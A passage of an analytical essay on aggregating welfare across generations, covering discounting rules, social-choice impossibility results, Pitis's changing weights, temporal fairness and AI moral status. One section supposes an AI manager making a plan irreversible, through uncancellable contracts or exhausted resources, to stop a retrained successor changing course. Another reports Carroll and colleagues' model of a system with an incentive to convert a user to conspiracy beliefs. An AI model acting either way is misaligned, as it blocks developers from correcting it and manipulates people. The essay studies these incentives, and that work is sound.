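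The rule rests on Hammond Equity for the Future, the condition about sacrifices that Asheim and colleagues proposed in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* against Koopmans's separability. Under this condition, cutting the first generation from 1 to 0.6 to raise everyone later from 0.10 to 0.13 cannot make a stream worse, because the first generation remains better off than the rest. With linear u, S and R both rise from 0.10 to 0.13. Under Chichilnisky's rule, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the sacrifice makes the stream worse, because C falls from 0.181 to 0.172.

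Sustainable discounted utilitarianism restricts Koopmans's separability of the present to streams in which welfare never falls, but keeps his other main conditions, including stationarity. It gives up strong Pareto. The stream (1, 0.5, 0.5, …) scores no higher than a constant stream of 0.5, so the rule would give a planner no reason to distribute a windfall that the first generation can't pass on. In growth models this causes no waste, since the present generation can invest whatever it doesn't consume. In *Sustainable growth*, Asheim (2016) finds that the paths the rule selects in these models are efficient.

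| Rule | Strong Pareto | Finite anonymity | Stationarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chichilnisky's rule | Yes | No | No |
| Rank-discounted | Only on streams one can sort from worst to best | Yes, and strong anonymity | Only on streams where welfare never falls |
| Sustainable discounted | Only on streams where welfare never falls | No | Yes |

The next table gives the values of five streams with linear u, γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1.

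| Stream | Discounted sum | Chichilnisky's rule | Rank-discounted | Sustainable discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, then always 1 | 0.860 | 0.874 | 0.855 | 0.860 |
| 0, 0.5, then always 1 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| 1, then always 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A hundred generations at 1, one at 0, then always 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| A thousand generations at 0, then always 1 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

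Swapping the first two generations changes every value except the rank-discounted one. In the fourth row, one miserable generation lives after a hundred good ones. Ordinary discounting gives its misery almost no weight, but rank-discounted and sustainable discounted utilitarianism give it as much weight as if it had come first.

In the last row, by contrast, both rules agree with the discounted sum, as they do whenever welfare never falls. The rules protect later generations from being worse off than earlier ones but give little weight to how well off a prosperous future is. People who care mainly about equality may find that reasonable, but those who think an endless good future could outweigh a thousand bad generations will not.

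### A plan that reverses itself

Under Chichilnisky's rule, a planner can make a plan and later want to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. An example again uses γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and linear u. Stream A gives 1 for 50 periods and then 0 forever. Stream B gives 0.89 forever. One period, the same under both plans, must pass before either stream can begin.

Judged from the start of that first period, everything after it has one more factor of 0.9 in the discounted part. The weight on the discounted value of A or B is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the weight on the limit is still 0.1. Leaving out the common first period, which adds the same amount to both, the values are:

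A: 0.81 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.806

B: 0.81 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.810

The planner chooses B. Once the first period has passed, the same rule gives the discounted part its full weight of 0.9:

A: 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.895

B: 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.890

The planner now chooses A, and everyone from the 51st period onwards gets nothing. If B were still available after eight periods of A, the planner would switch back to B, because A would have only 42 good periods left and be worth 0.889.

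The limit in Chichilnisky's rule acts like a discounted sum with γ very close to 1, so Asheim and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise between a planner who discounts and one who does not. As a date approaches, the discounting planner gains influence over what happens then. The work-and-play agent failed to follow its own plan for a similar reason.

Rank-discounted utilitarianism can also reverse its ranking as time passes. In an example from Asheim and colleagues, γ is 0.5 and the choice is between 0.4 forever and (0.4, 0, 1, 1, …). Sorted from worst to best, the second stream is (0, 0.4, 1, 1, …), which has the value 0.35, so 0.4 forever ranks higher. Once the first generation has passed, the second stream becomes (0, 1, 1, …), which has the value 0.5 and ranks above 0.4 forever. The ranking reverses because the first generation's welfare, though the same in both streams, took up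 a place in the second stream's ordering and pushed the well-off generations down to smaller weights.

### Binding later planners

Since neither rule is stationary, a planner who adopts one must give up time consistency or time invariance.

Time consistency requires later planners to follow the first planner's ranking. Under Chichilnisky's rule, the weight on the discounted part then shrinks over time relative to the weight on the limit. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the limit has 10 percent of the total weight at the start, 48 percent after 20 periods and 96 percent after 50. The first planner's ranking would therefore require a planner 50 periods on to cut the welfare of the next ten generations from 0.5 to 0 if this raised the limit by 0.016, although no possible rise in the limit could have justified the same cut for the first ten generations.

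Under rank-discounted utilitarianism, a planner bound in this way needs a record of everyone's past welfare, because the ranking still includes earlier generations. In the last example, the second generation would have to reject (0, 1, 1, …) because an earlier generation had a welfare level of 0.4. Two planners facing identical futures might therefore have to choose differently because their pasts differ.

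### Letting planners re-evaluate

If each planner instead applies the rule afresh, a plan is useful only if later planners will carry it out. Asheim and colleagues argue that a non-stationary rule isn't irrational if the planner anticipates what later planners will do and picks the best plan they will follow. Successive planners are then players in a game. The usual solution is a Markov-perfect equilibrium, a strategy that depends only on the current situation and that no planner can improve on if later planners follow it.

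A small example shows how the game can go wrong under Chichilnisky's rule. Everyone starts at 0.5. At any date, one generation can drop to 0 for its own period and raise every later generation to 0.54. With the same γ and α, the first planner values the possible dates for the sacrifice as follows.

| Period of the sacrifice | 1 | 2 | 12 | 50 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.4914 | 0.4927 | 0.5000 | 0.5039 | 0.5000 |

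(At period 12 the value is just above 0.5.) Delaying the sacrifice is better, because discounting shrinks its net loss and the limit rises by the same amount whenever it happens. But postponing it forever loses the gain, so there is no best plan. Whatever date the planner chooses, the next is better. Every planner who re-evaluates would like a distant successor to make the sacrifice, and each does better by not making it, whatever the others do, so nobody ever makes it and the weight on the limit has no effect.

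### The game in the Ramsey growth model

In the Ramsey growth model, economists study the same problem with a stock of capital. Output rises with the stock but at a diminishing rate, and each generation divides output between its own welfare and additions to the stock. A planner who maximises the discounted sum moves the stock towards the level at which the return on capital equals the discount rate, about 11 percent when γ is 0.9. If the stock starts below this level, it grows and so does welfare, but if it starts above, the planner runs it down and later generations are worse off. Asheim and Ekeland (2014), in *Generations playing a Chichilnisky game*, interpret a small initial stock as a young economy where people must decide how much to save, and a large one as a natural resource that they must decide how much to conserve.

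Chichilnisky's rule has no best plan in this model either. A planner can always gain by following the discounted path a little longer before switching to one that favours the far future, but never switching is worse. If each generation re-evaluates the plan, following the discounted path is an equilibrium. The stock on that path approaches the same level wherever it starts, so no single generation can change the long-run level, and each maximises only the discounted sum.

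Asheim and Ekeland show that planners can conserve more in other equilibria if the initial stock is large and strategies can change abruptly at a threshold. In one version that Asheim and colleagues describe, planners keep the stock above a threshold, but if any planner lets it fall below, all later planners follow the ordinary discounted path. A single generation can therefore affect the infinite future, because its overuse would trigger a permanent decline. For a range of thresholds, fear of losing the higher long-run stock leads each generation to conserve.

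Asheim and Ekeland assume that each generation coordinates on the best equilibrium, or nearly the best, knowing that later generations will do the same. Asheim reports that the outcome then depends on the return on capital at the initial stock. If the return is above the discount rate, the economy grows exactly as under discounting. If it is between the discount rate and 1 − α times that rate, planners hold the stock constant. If it is lower still, they run the stock down. The rule was designed to prevent dictatorship of the present, but the protection it adds is modest. With a discount rate of 5 percent and α at 0.1, it conserves only those additional stocks whose return is between 4.5 and 5 percent.

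Rank-discounted utilitarianism does better in this model. Its best plan follows the discounted path if the initial stock is small, and otherwise holds the stock constant so that everyone has the same welfare. Later planners who re-evaluate have no reason to depart from it, although the rule can lead planners to change plans in other settings. But the game also has a bad equilibrium, in which each generation consumes all output and a fixed share of the capital. If everyone expects this to continue, welfare will fall towards zero whatever the present generation does. The rule gives such a stream the lowest possible value, so saving appears pointless. Asheim and colleagues rule this outcome out with a stricter equilibrium concept, arguing that planners could agree on the best plan they would all follow.

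Sustainable discounted utilitarianism selects the same paths as rank discounting, and because it is stationary, planners who re-evaluate do not come into conflict. Asheim used three kinds of growth model to test whether each of several criteria selects a unique, time-consistent path, avoids waste, adjusts growth to what the economy can produce, and leaves no later generation worse off than the present one. Rank-discounted and sustainable discounted utilitarianism passed in all three kinds of model, while Chichilnisky's rule did not.

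### AI systems that developers retrain or replace

The planners in these models are generations of people, and none of these economists discusses AI. But a developer who retrains or replaces an AI system creates a sequence of planners with the same structure. Suppose successive systems manage the same forest or power grid under Chichilnisky's rule. Copying the rule into each new system is not enough to preserve the plan. If the developer resets the clock at each deployment, perhaps without noticing that this is a choice, the new system re-evaluates everything and, in the example above, drops B for A. To preserve the plan, the new system would have to count time from the first system's deployment, which puts growing weight on the limit. Under rank discounting, it would also need its predecessors' records of past welfare.

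A system that foresees the reversal has a motive to prevent it. In the worked example, the first planner would give up to 0.045 of the first generation's welfare to make B irreversible. An AI manager might do this by signing contracts that its successor cannot cancel, or by using up the resources that A requires. If the rule is sound, these steps protect everyone after the 50th period. But developers also replace systems because they find mistakes in them, and the same steps would lock in those mistakes.

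If developers leave each system free to re-evaluate, frequent replacement makes postponement worse. In the sacrifice example, a system that can keep to its own plan for 20 periods could schedule the sacrifice for the last one. It would value that plan at 0.502, slightly more than never making the sacrifice. A system that expects to be in charge for only one period can't do this. Conservation through a threshold remains possible, but each system must then predict how its successors would respond to overuse. Because the game has several equilibria, it can't predict this just from knowing that they will use the same rule.

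Sustainable discounted utilitarianism avoids the dilemma, as ordinary discounting does. A retrained system that counts time from its own start will keep its predecessor's plan if both make the same forecasts and use the same discount factor γ, period length and function u. If engineers lower γ between versions to make training more stable, the new system may abandon the old plan even though its rule is stationary.

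## Aggregating each generation's preferences about the future

The rules so far combine welfare levels and ignore what each generation wants for the others. An AI manager could instead combine every generation's ranking of whole plans. Social choice theory studies how to turn many individual rankings into a collective one, and its results for infinitely many generations are discouraging. Most of the rules that meet its conditions give the first generation, or the preferences people held at the start, far more influence than those that come later.

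### Dictatorship of the first generation

Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns rules that turn any combination of finitely many people's rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive collective ranking. Such a rule must have a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, if it satisfies two conditions. Weak Pareto requires the rule to rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

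With infinitely many generations, Arrow's conditions no longer force a dictatorship. Bossert and Suzumura (2010) explain why in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, using Bengt Hansson's earlier result about decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. Under Arrow's conditions, either a coalition or everyone outside it is decisive, and the overlap of two decisive coalitions is also decisive. Taking overlaps in a finite population eventually leaves a single person, the dictator, but in an infinite population the coalitions can keep shrinking without ever narrowing to one person. However, the rules without a dictator rely on the axiom of choice, so nobody can write one down explicitly.

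In 1978, John Ferejohn and Talbot Page added time to Arrow's framework by requiring the collective ranking to be stationary, with stationarity defined by a shared first option instead of a shared first welfare level. They showed that any rule satisfying this requirement and Arrow's conditions would make the first generation a dictator. They left open whether such a rule exists.

Edward Packel answered in 1980 that none does. No complete collective ranking satisfies weak Pareto and stationarity for every combination of preferences, even if it may be intransitive and violate independence. Bossert and Suzumura drop completeness as well, and show that the impossibility remains when generations care only about their own period and later ones. Their proof uses two options, A and B, one of which society chooses in each period. Odd-numbered generations want B in their own period and even-numbered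 generations want A. The first generation also has a view about the third period: if two plans give it the same option, it prefers the plan with B in period three. Now take three plans:

good = (B, A, B, A, B, A, …)

bad = (A, B, A, B, A, B, …)

mixed = (A, A, B, A, B, A, …)

1. Everyone prefers mixed to bad. The first generation gets A in both but likes the B in period three, and each later generation gets its favourite only in mixed. By weak Pareto, mixed ranks above bad.
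2. Both plans begin with A. Removing it turns mixed into bad and bad into good, so by stationarity bad ranks above good.
3. Yet every generation gets its favourite in good and none does in bad, so by weak Pareto good ranks above bad.

Even a dictatorship of the first generation fails here, because that generation's own preferences aren't stationary.

Bossert and Suzumura think Ferejohn and Page's stationarity condition is at fault, because it still counts the first generation's preferences about later periods after the first period has passed. If generations are selfish, caring only about what happens in their own period, a rule can satisfy weak Pareto and this kind of stationarity, but Bossert and Suzumura's example of such a rule is bizarre. It applies the first generation's tastes to every period, so in the fiftieth period society follows what the first generation would have liked there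 and ignores the people living then.

They therefore propose that when the first period drops out, the first generation's preferences drop out too. If generations are selfish, only one rule satisfies this condition, Arrow's two conditions, and the requirement that society be indifferent whenever everyone is. They call this rule a chronological dictatorship. The first generation decides unless it is indifferent, in which case the second decides, and so on. In the forest example, this rule would rank the steady plan above felling, because the first generation gets 0.25 instead of 0.1. It would also rank a plan that gave the first generation 0.26 and everyone else nothing above the steady plan.

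### Why power goes to whoever is first in line

Removing the first period renumbers the generations, so the second becomes the first and the third becomes the second. Suppose the rule made the second generation the dictator. That generation would decide the ranking of two plans that agree in the first period. Once that period was removed, the original third generation would be second and would decide instead, and it may disagree with the original second generation. A dictatorship of the first generation doesn't have this problem. If two plans agree in the first period, a selfish first generation is indifferent between them, so the choice passes to the second generation, which is also in charge after the renumbering.

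The same shift rules out large decisive coalitions. Suppose every generation prefers A to B in its own period, and the even-numbered generations form a decisive coalition. They prefer (A, A, B, A, B, A, …) to (A, B, A, B, A, B, …), so society does too. Removing the first A from both sequences must leave society's preference unchanged, so society prefers (A, B, A, B, …) to (B, A, B, A, …). But the generations that are now even-numbered prefer the second sequence, which gives them A instead of B, and this contradicts the assumption that they are decisive. A parallel argument rules out the coalition of odd-numbered generations from the third onward. By Hansson's result, one of these two coalitions would be decisive if the first generation were not a dictator, so the first generation must be a dictator.

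Bossert and Suzumura assume that generations are selfish, which is a strong assumption here because the reason for consulting preferences was that people may care what happens to their descendants. Without it, the chronological dictatorship no longer works. If the first generation cared about the second period, it could decide between two plans that are identical in the first period, and the second generation could reverse that decision after the renumbering.

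Arrow's framework also leaves out how strongly anyone prefers one plan to another. An AI system trained on numerical rewards usually has this information, or operates as if it does, and can add up the parties' values instead of choosing between their rankings.

### Parties with different discount factors

Pitis asks whether addition solves the problem when the parties discount the future at different rates. The parties may be people, objectives or successive generations of principals, as Pitis calls those whom a system serves. The axioms concern prospects, each consisting of a state and a policy to follow from there:

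- The ranking of prospects satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory. It is complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change how they rank.
- What a policy would do in situations that can never arise makes no difference.
- The ranking is dynamically consistent: two ways of continuing after an action rank the same before the action as after it.
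- If every party is indifferent between two prospects, so is the system.

For a single party, a Markovian reward with a discount factor can satisfy these axioms. Pitis proves that when parties have different discount factors, no Markovian reward for the system can satisfy the axioms while giving weight to every party, except in special cases where the parties' values don't vary independently.

The proof has two steps. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the axioms on expected utility and unanimous indifference force the system's value to be a weighted sum of the parties' values. With two parties, write V₁ and V₂ for the values that they give to everything from tomorrow on. Judged tomorrow, the system's value is

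w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. Judged today, the same future contributes

w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂

because each party discounts it by its own factor. Dynamic consistency requires the two sums to rank all possible futures in the same way. If V₁ and V₂ can vary independently, the second sum must then be a multiple of the first, which means that γ₁ = γ₂. Giving one party all the weight also satisfies the condition, but that is a dictatorship again.

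In the work-and-play example, one party values play at 0.5 with a factor of 0.5, and the other values work at 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Both have a weight of 1. Four courses of action have these values on the first day:

| Course of action | Value on day 1 |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play on day 1, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play on days 1 and 2, then always work | 3.18 |

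An agent that re-evaluates every morning never starts work and plays every day instead. If we treat each day's combined preferences as those of a separate generation, every generation values working every day at 3.00 and playing every day at only 1.00. Re-evaluation therefore violates strong Pareto for preferences as well as time consistency.

### Weights that shrink at different rates

Pitis's repair is to let the weights change. After each step, each party's weight shrinks by that party's own discount factor:

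wᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢ wᵢ(t)

(Multiplying all the weights by a common number makes no difference to the choice.) The system then compares 0.5 times the first party's weight with 0.3 times the second's:

| Day | Weight of the play party | Weight of the work party | Value of playing | Value of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

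The agent plays once and works from then on, as it planned. Its reward is no longer Markovian in the original states, because the same action in the same state is worth different amounts on different days. Standard learning methods apply again if the state also includes each party's current weight, which adds only one number per party.

The larger drawback is ethical, because the changing weights preserve exactly the trade-offs that the parties would have made on the first day. In the example, the plan is worth 3.20 when judged from the first day, which is the highest value available. Judged from each later day it is worth 3.00, although a day of play followed by work would again have been worth 3.20. Influence also shifts towards the more patient party, whose weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of 1.8 a day. Even if that party started with a thousandth of the other's weight,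 it would have the greater weight after 12 days. With yearly discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99 the shift is slower, but the more patient party's relative weight still grows more than 25,000-fold in a thousand years.

That may be acceptable for two objectives of one person, but it is harder to defend for generations. People born in the thousandth year might be just as divided between patience and impatience as the founders were, and the rule would still settle their disputes as the founders wanted. Planners face the same choice between consistency and invariance under Chichilnisky's rule, and Pitis's repair keeps consistency rather than invariance.

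### Giving later preferences a say

Pitis considers two compromises. Under N-step commitment, the system keeps its plan for N steps and then starts again with fresh weights. In the example, it would play on the first day of each N-step block and work on the other days. The value on day 1 is as follows.

| Length of commitment in days | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on day 1 | 1.00 | 2.09 | 2.78 | 3.04 | 3.19 |

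Longer commitments are better for the first day, and they can also be better for most later days. If the plan is remade every ten days, day 1 has a value of 3.04, compared with 3.20 if its original plan continued. The first day of each later block also has a value of 3.04, slightly above the 3.00 it would have under the original plan. The other nine days in each block have values from 2.73 to 2.84, all below the 3.00 that the original plan would give them, because the play days still to come are bad by those days' preferences. In this example, replanning every ten days therefore benefits only the first day of each later block, and most days would be better off under the original plan.

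Historical discounting, the second compromise, gradually reduces the weight of past preferences instead of cancelling it at fixed dates. A higher value of the parameter η, which ranges from 0 to 1, brings the outcome closer to the first period's preferences. Pitis reports a first-period value of 2.635 when η is 0, 3.105 when it is 0.9 and 3.200 when it is 1. The value is about 3 percent below that of the first period's best plan when η is 0.9 and 18 percent below when η is 0. Even at 0, it is far higher than the value of playing every day.

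Pitis also states that this approach is Pareto efficient and that it satisfies tail anonymity, a condition meant to secure equal treatment for later generations. Pitis gives proofs for the impossibility theorem and the repair with changing weights, but not for either of these claims. The gap matters because fairness to later generations is the reason for preferring this method to the plain repair, and a good score for the first period is not evidence that later generations are treated fairly.

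### Taking turns

In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) discuss Pitis's argument as part of the wider question of how to judge a system that serves different people at different times. They suggest a standard called temporal pluralism, under which a system may side with one group now and another later, as long as its decisions as a whole reflect everyone's values. They give the example of an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes, and can please all five over a series of bookings but not with any single one.

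The method comes from *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023), which studies decisions that affect several stakeholders over time. The paper compares two plans for delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B in four monthly shipments. The first plan sends 20,000 doses a month to A for two months, then 20,000 a month to B for two months. The second sends each country 10,000 doses every month. Each country receives 40,000 doses under either plan, but B waits two months under the first, and people may fall ill in the meantime.

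Whether a plan counts as fair therefore depends on when we check. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish between long-term fairness, judged only at the end; periodic fairness, judged at regular intervals; and anytime fairness, judged at every step. Under bounded fairness, the checks are triggered by events, such as the delivery of each further million doses. Each version needs a measure of how well every stakeholder has done so far and a way of combining these measures across people and dates. In the restaurant example, Klassen and colleagues multiply the measures, treating each friend at each check as a separate individual, so the whole score is low if any friend does badly in one stretch of bookings.

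All of this requires memory, because a clinic's current stock doesn't show who received earlier deliveries. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can replace the full history only if the measure of how people are doing takes finitely many values and a machine with finitely many internal states can compute the current value. An ever-growing count of doses doesn't meet these conditions, though a system that runs for a limited time can still store it. In one experiment, a simulated shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and gives it to one of five customers, who may or may not be at the counter. The researchers' algorithm keeps a tally of past doughnuts and, after each real step, also learns from what would have happened if the tally had been different. It reached fairer allocations than algorithms that learned only from real experience.

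Over longer periods the tally itself becomes a problem. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose discounting the past. At each step the memory of what a person has received shrinks by a factor, here written δ, before the new benefit is added:

new memory = δ × old memory + new benefit

If no benefit exceeds 1, the discounted memory cannot exceed 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9. Rounded to the nearest tenth, it has about a hundred possible values however long the system runs, whereas a full tally could have about 10,000 after a thousand steps. In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, a learning agent found fair policies with the discounted memory but failed with the full tally as the horizon grew.

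Kumar and Yeoh also argue on ethical grounds that fully compensating a latecomer may be unfair to the person who was there first. Suppose that Alice is alone for ten steps and receives a benefit of 1 at each, and then Bob arrives. A system that counts all past benefits in full and always helps whoever has less would give Bob the next ten benefits, to make up for a time when he wasn't there. With δ at 0.9, Alice's remembered total has faded to about 6.5 when Bob arrives, and he gets five benefits in a row before her next turn.

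Pitis's weights change only with the date, whatever anyone has received, while a fairness memory tracks who has gained and who has lost. A system could need both. Turn-taking depends on the parties still being there when their turn comes, so it suits people whose lives overlap, but generations mostly don't. No later decision can compensate people who are dead, and those not yet born can benefit only from what earlier generations leave them. Across centuries, a fairness memory can therefore record an unfairness but help correct only the part that falls on people still to come.

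### Preferences that the system itself has shaped

An AI system in wide use for decades would influence what people want, but the discussion so far has treated each generation's preferences as fixed facts for the system to discover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this influence for a single person whose preferences change over time, partly because of the system.

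In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at 100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. They also prove a more general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If people are on average easier to satisfy after the change, a system that looks far enough ahead has an incentive to cause it.

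This problem gets worse as the system gives more weight to the future. If leaving Bob alone is worth 0, converting him is worthwhile for a system that discounts once its discount factor exceeds 0.5. A high discount factor protects later generations when their preferences are fixed, but it also increases the reward for changing preferences that can be changed. Shortening the horizon doesn't solve the problem, because a recommender that looks only one step ahead may offer clickbait, which pleases users now but loses their trust later.

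Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system. They differ mainly in whose preferences judge each step:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person holds at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those held at the end | Earlier objections to the influence don't count |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Locks in early preferences |
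| Natural shifts | Those the person would have held without the system | Can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those held at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic | Those held now, with only the next step counting | Allows quick forms of influence and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
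| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

The last of these, ParetoUD, first rules out any policy that some possible set of preferences ranks below leaving the system inactive. It then rules out any policy that could be improved for some sets of preferences without making it worse for others. In Bob's case, the only policy left is to keep the system inactive.

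Carroll and colleagues suggest that the changing preferences in their model could be those of a whole society. If we replace one person's successive selves with generations, several of the earlier proposals reappear. Judging everything by initial preferences resembles a dictatorship of the first generation, and Pitis's repair comes close to it, because its weights always reflect the first day's trade-offs. Carroll and colleagues show that an objective based on initial preferences can still lead a system to influence people, even though no change in what people want can raise the score. In one of their examples, Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later recovers, and the system converts him back. In another, adapted from Parfit, a man most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and the system pushes him into it and keeps him there. Through such a system, founders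 who want their descendants to live in a certain way could do the same to people who never shared that wish.

Real-time judgment, where each generation assesses its own period, keeps the founders' preferences from governing later generations, but it rewards a system for raising generations that are easy to please. Klassen and colleagues add that a society with less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy, and that a system could reduce that variety by changing people's minds or by influencing who makes up the population. Later generations are especially vulnerable because people who grow up with the system may have no earlier preferences to compare with, whereas Bob had a view before the system changed him.

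Good and bad influence can have the same mathematical description. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the system's influence on Bob look welcome, as when a teacher gets a reluctant pupil interested in a subject. Anyone who combines the preferences of successive generations therefore has to decide which changes were legitimate, using some standard beyond the preferences themselves.

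*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that combined preferences may not reflect people's welfare or what is morally acceptable, and that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake. For a forest manager, such a standard might be a duty of stewardship that no single generation could vote away. This removes the system's incentive to make people want less, provided it can't influence the standard. Earlier generations would still have an advantage, because people who don't exist yet can't negotiate. Present people would have to set the terms on their behalf and decide how easily later generations could change those terms.

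## Whether and how AI agents count

People who set terms on behalf of later generations must decide whether the AI agents in those generations count. Developers can copy AI agents, so counting them could make a generation a hundred times larger.

AI agents might matter only as tools, through their effects on people. They might instead count as humanity's successors, on equal terms with humans. Or they might count in proportion to the probability that they have welfare.

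### The case for tools

Suleyman (2025), who heads Microsoft AI, argues in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* that developers should build AI "for people; not to be a person". He warns that if systems that merely seem conscious convince people that AI can suffer, those people will demand legal protection for it (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He recommends that AI systems never claim to have feelings or a wish to live independently of us (quoted in Willison, 2025). This worry matters for aggregating welfare because a planner who counted a trillion agents that feel nothing would sacrifice human welfare for no one's benefit.

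According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), scientists broadly agree that current AI systems aren't conscious but disagree about why. Computational functionalists think the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, so a future AI system could be conscious. Biological naturalists think consciousness occurs only in the right kind of biological system, so no AI system running on computer chips would ever be conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Seth as a defender of the biological view. Seth concludes that we should worry less about AI suffering than about being misled into granting AI systems moral standing.

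A rule for many generations must also cover systems that nobody has built yet, so the agreement about current systems is not enough to support the tool view. The view also requires that no AI system will ever have welfare, which functionalists have no reason to accept. Suleyman's design advice doesn't resolve this question, because a system trained to deny having feelings would do so whether or not it had them.

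### The case for probabilities

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 percent probability that such minds are possible, a 40 percent probability that someone will create one by 2040, and 65 percent by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds likely or important. But even a 5 percent probability would be hard to ignore when there are many agents.

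*Artificial Persons* quotes Sebo and Long's premise that humans have a duty to consider any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an imagined AI system called Antony, arguing that it is plausible enough that he is conscious, and that he would matter even if he weren't. *Artificial Persons* also argues that systems permanently without experience could have moral standing, though most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that a system could have welfare without experience. If such a system had rights but no welfare, a welfare stream would not include its standing.

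A duty to consider a being doesn't determine how much weight it should get. The proportional view multiplies the probability that the being has welfare by the level it would have if it did. An agent with a 20 percent chance of having welfare, and a level of 0.1 if it does, counts as 0.02. A discount for extinction risk works the same way.

The expected value can hide a large gamble. If a trillion agents share one design, probably either nearly all of them have welfare or nearly none do. A planner who gives them a weight of 20 percent therefore accepts an 80 percent chance that any sacrifice for them achieves nothing. *Artificial Persons* discusses a proposal to build only systems that are clearly conscious or clearly not. This would avoid the gamble only if people could identify such systems.

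### The case for successors

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express the tool and successor views in a single formula for total welfare:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) [U(C) + λV(X)] dt

Here r is the discount rate, C is human consumption, and X is unverified AI activity that departs from what people intended. X equals (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of AI labour, s is the share that people can verify, and τ measures alignment from 0 to 1. This activity uses resources that people could otherwise consume or invest.

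If the parameter λ is 0, AI is a tool and X is pure waste, which Catalini and colleagues call the parasite view. If λ is 1, X is the consumption of humanity's descendants, and even a collapse of human consumption is acceptable if V(X) is large enough to compensate.

The successor view has some appeal because each human generation hands the economy over to the next, and people don't usually regard what the new generation consumes as stolen. Someone who thinks the value of welfare can't depend on when someone is born may also doubt that it can depend on whether they are made of cells.

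But λ combines the factual question of whether AI agents have welfare with the ethical question of how much that welfare should count. If they have none, a society that sets λ at 1 leaves its resources to agents that cannot benefit from them. The formula also omits any welfare of AI agents that do what people want, because X is zero when alignment is perfect. Catalini and colleagues mostly discuss the two extremes, but an intermediate λ could represent the probability that AI agents have welfare.

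Humans could also lose their share of the economy without anyone choosing a successor. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates AI farmers who trade crops, make beer, and either send it to humans or use it to acquire more farms. Farmers who share grow more slowly, so those who simply share soon disappear. Sharing lasts longest when enough farmers both share and refuse to trade with those who don't. This selection favours agents that expand, whether or not they have any welfare.

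### How numbers take over

Suppose that 10 billion humans, each with a welfare level of 0.7, are joined by a trillion AI agents at 0.1 each. Total welfare rises from 7 billion to 107 billion, while the average falls from 0.7 to about 0.11. The expansion is therefore better on the total view, which ranks populations by total welfare, and worse on the average view.

A life at 0 on the scale must be neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. Moving the zero changes every total by the same amount when the population is fixed, so the ranking stays the same, but it can change the ranking when the population grows. If the neutral level were really 0.1, the trillion agents would add nothing to the total.

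Now suppose that the expansion lowers each human's welfare by 0.2. Humans lose 2 billion in total and the AI agents gain 100 billion, so the total still rises if an AI agent's welfare counts for more than 2 percent of a human's. The expected total would stay the same if the agents had a 2 percent chance of having welfare that counts as much as a human's, or a 20 percent chance of having welfare that counts a tenth as much.

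The result depends on the number of agents. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though these figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Shiller defines digital minds by observable traits, such as stable goals and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they have experiences. A high estimate based on likely uses gives about 91 billion in 2050, and an optimistic projection of computing power gives 284 billion. The table shows how much each agent's welfare would have to count to offset the human loss of 2 billion.

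| AI agents at 0.1 | Weight needed, relative to a human |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1,000% |
| 20 billion | 100% |
| 91 billion | 22% |
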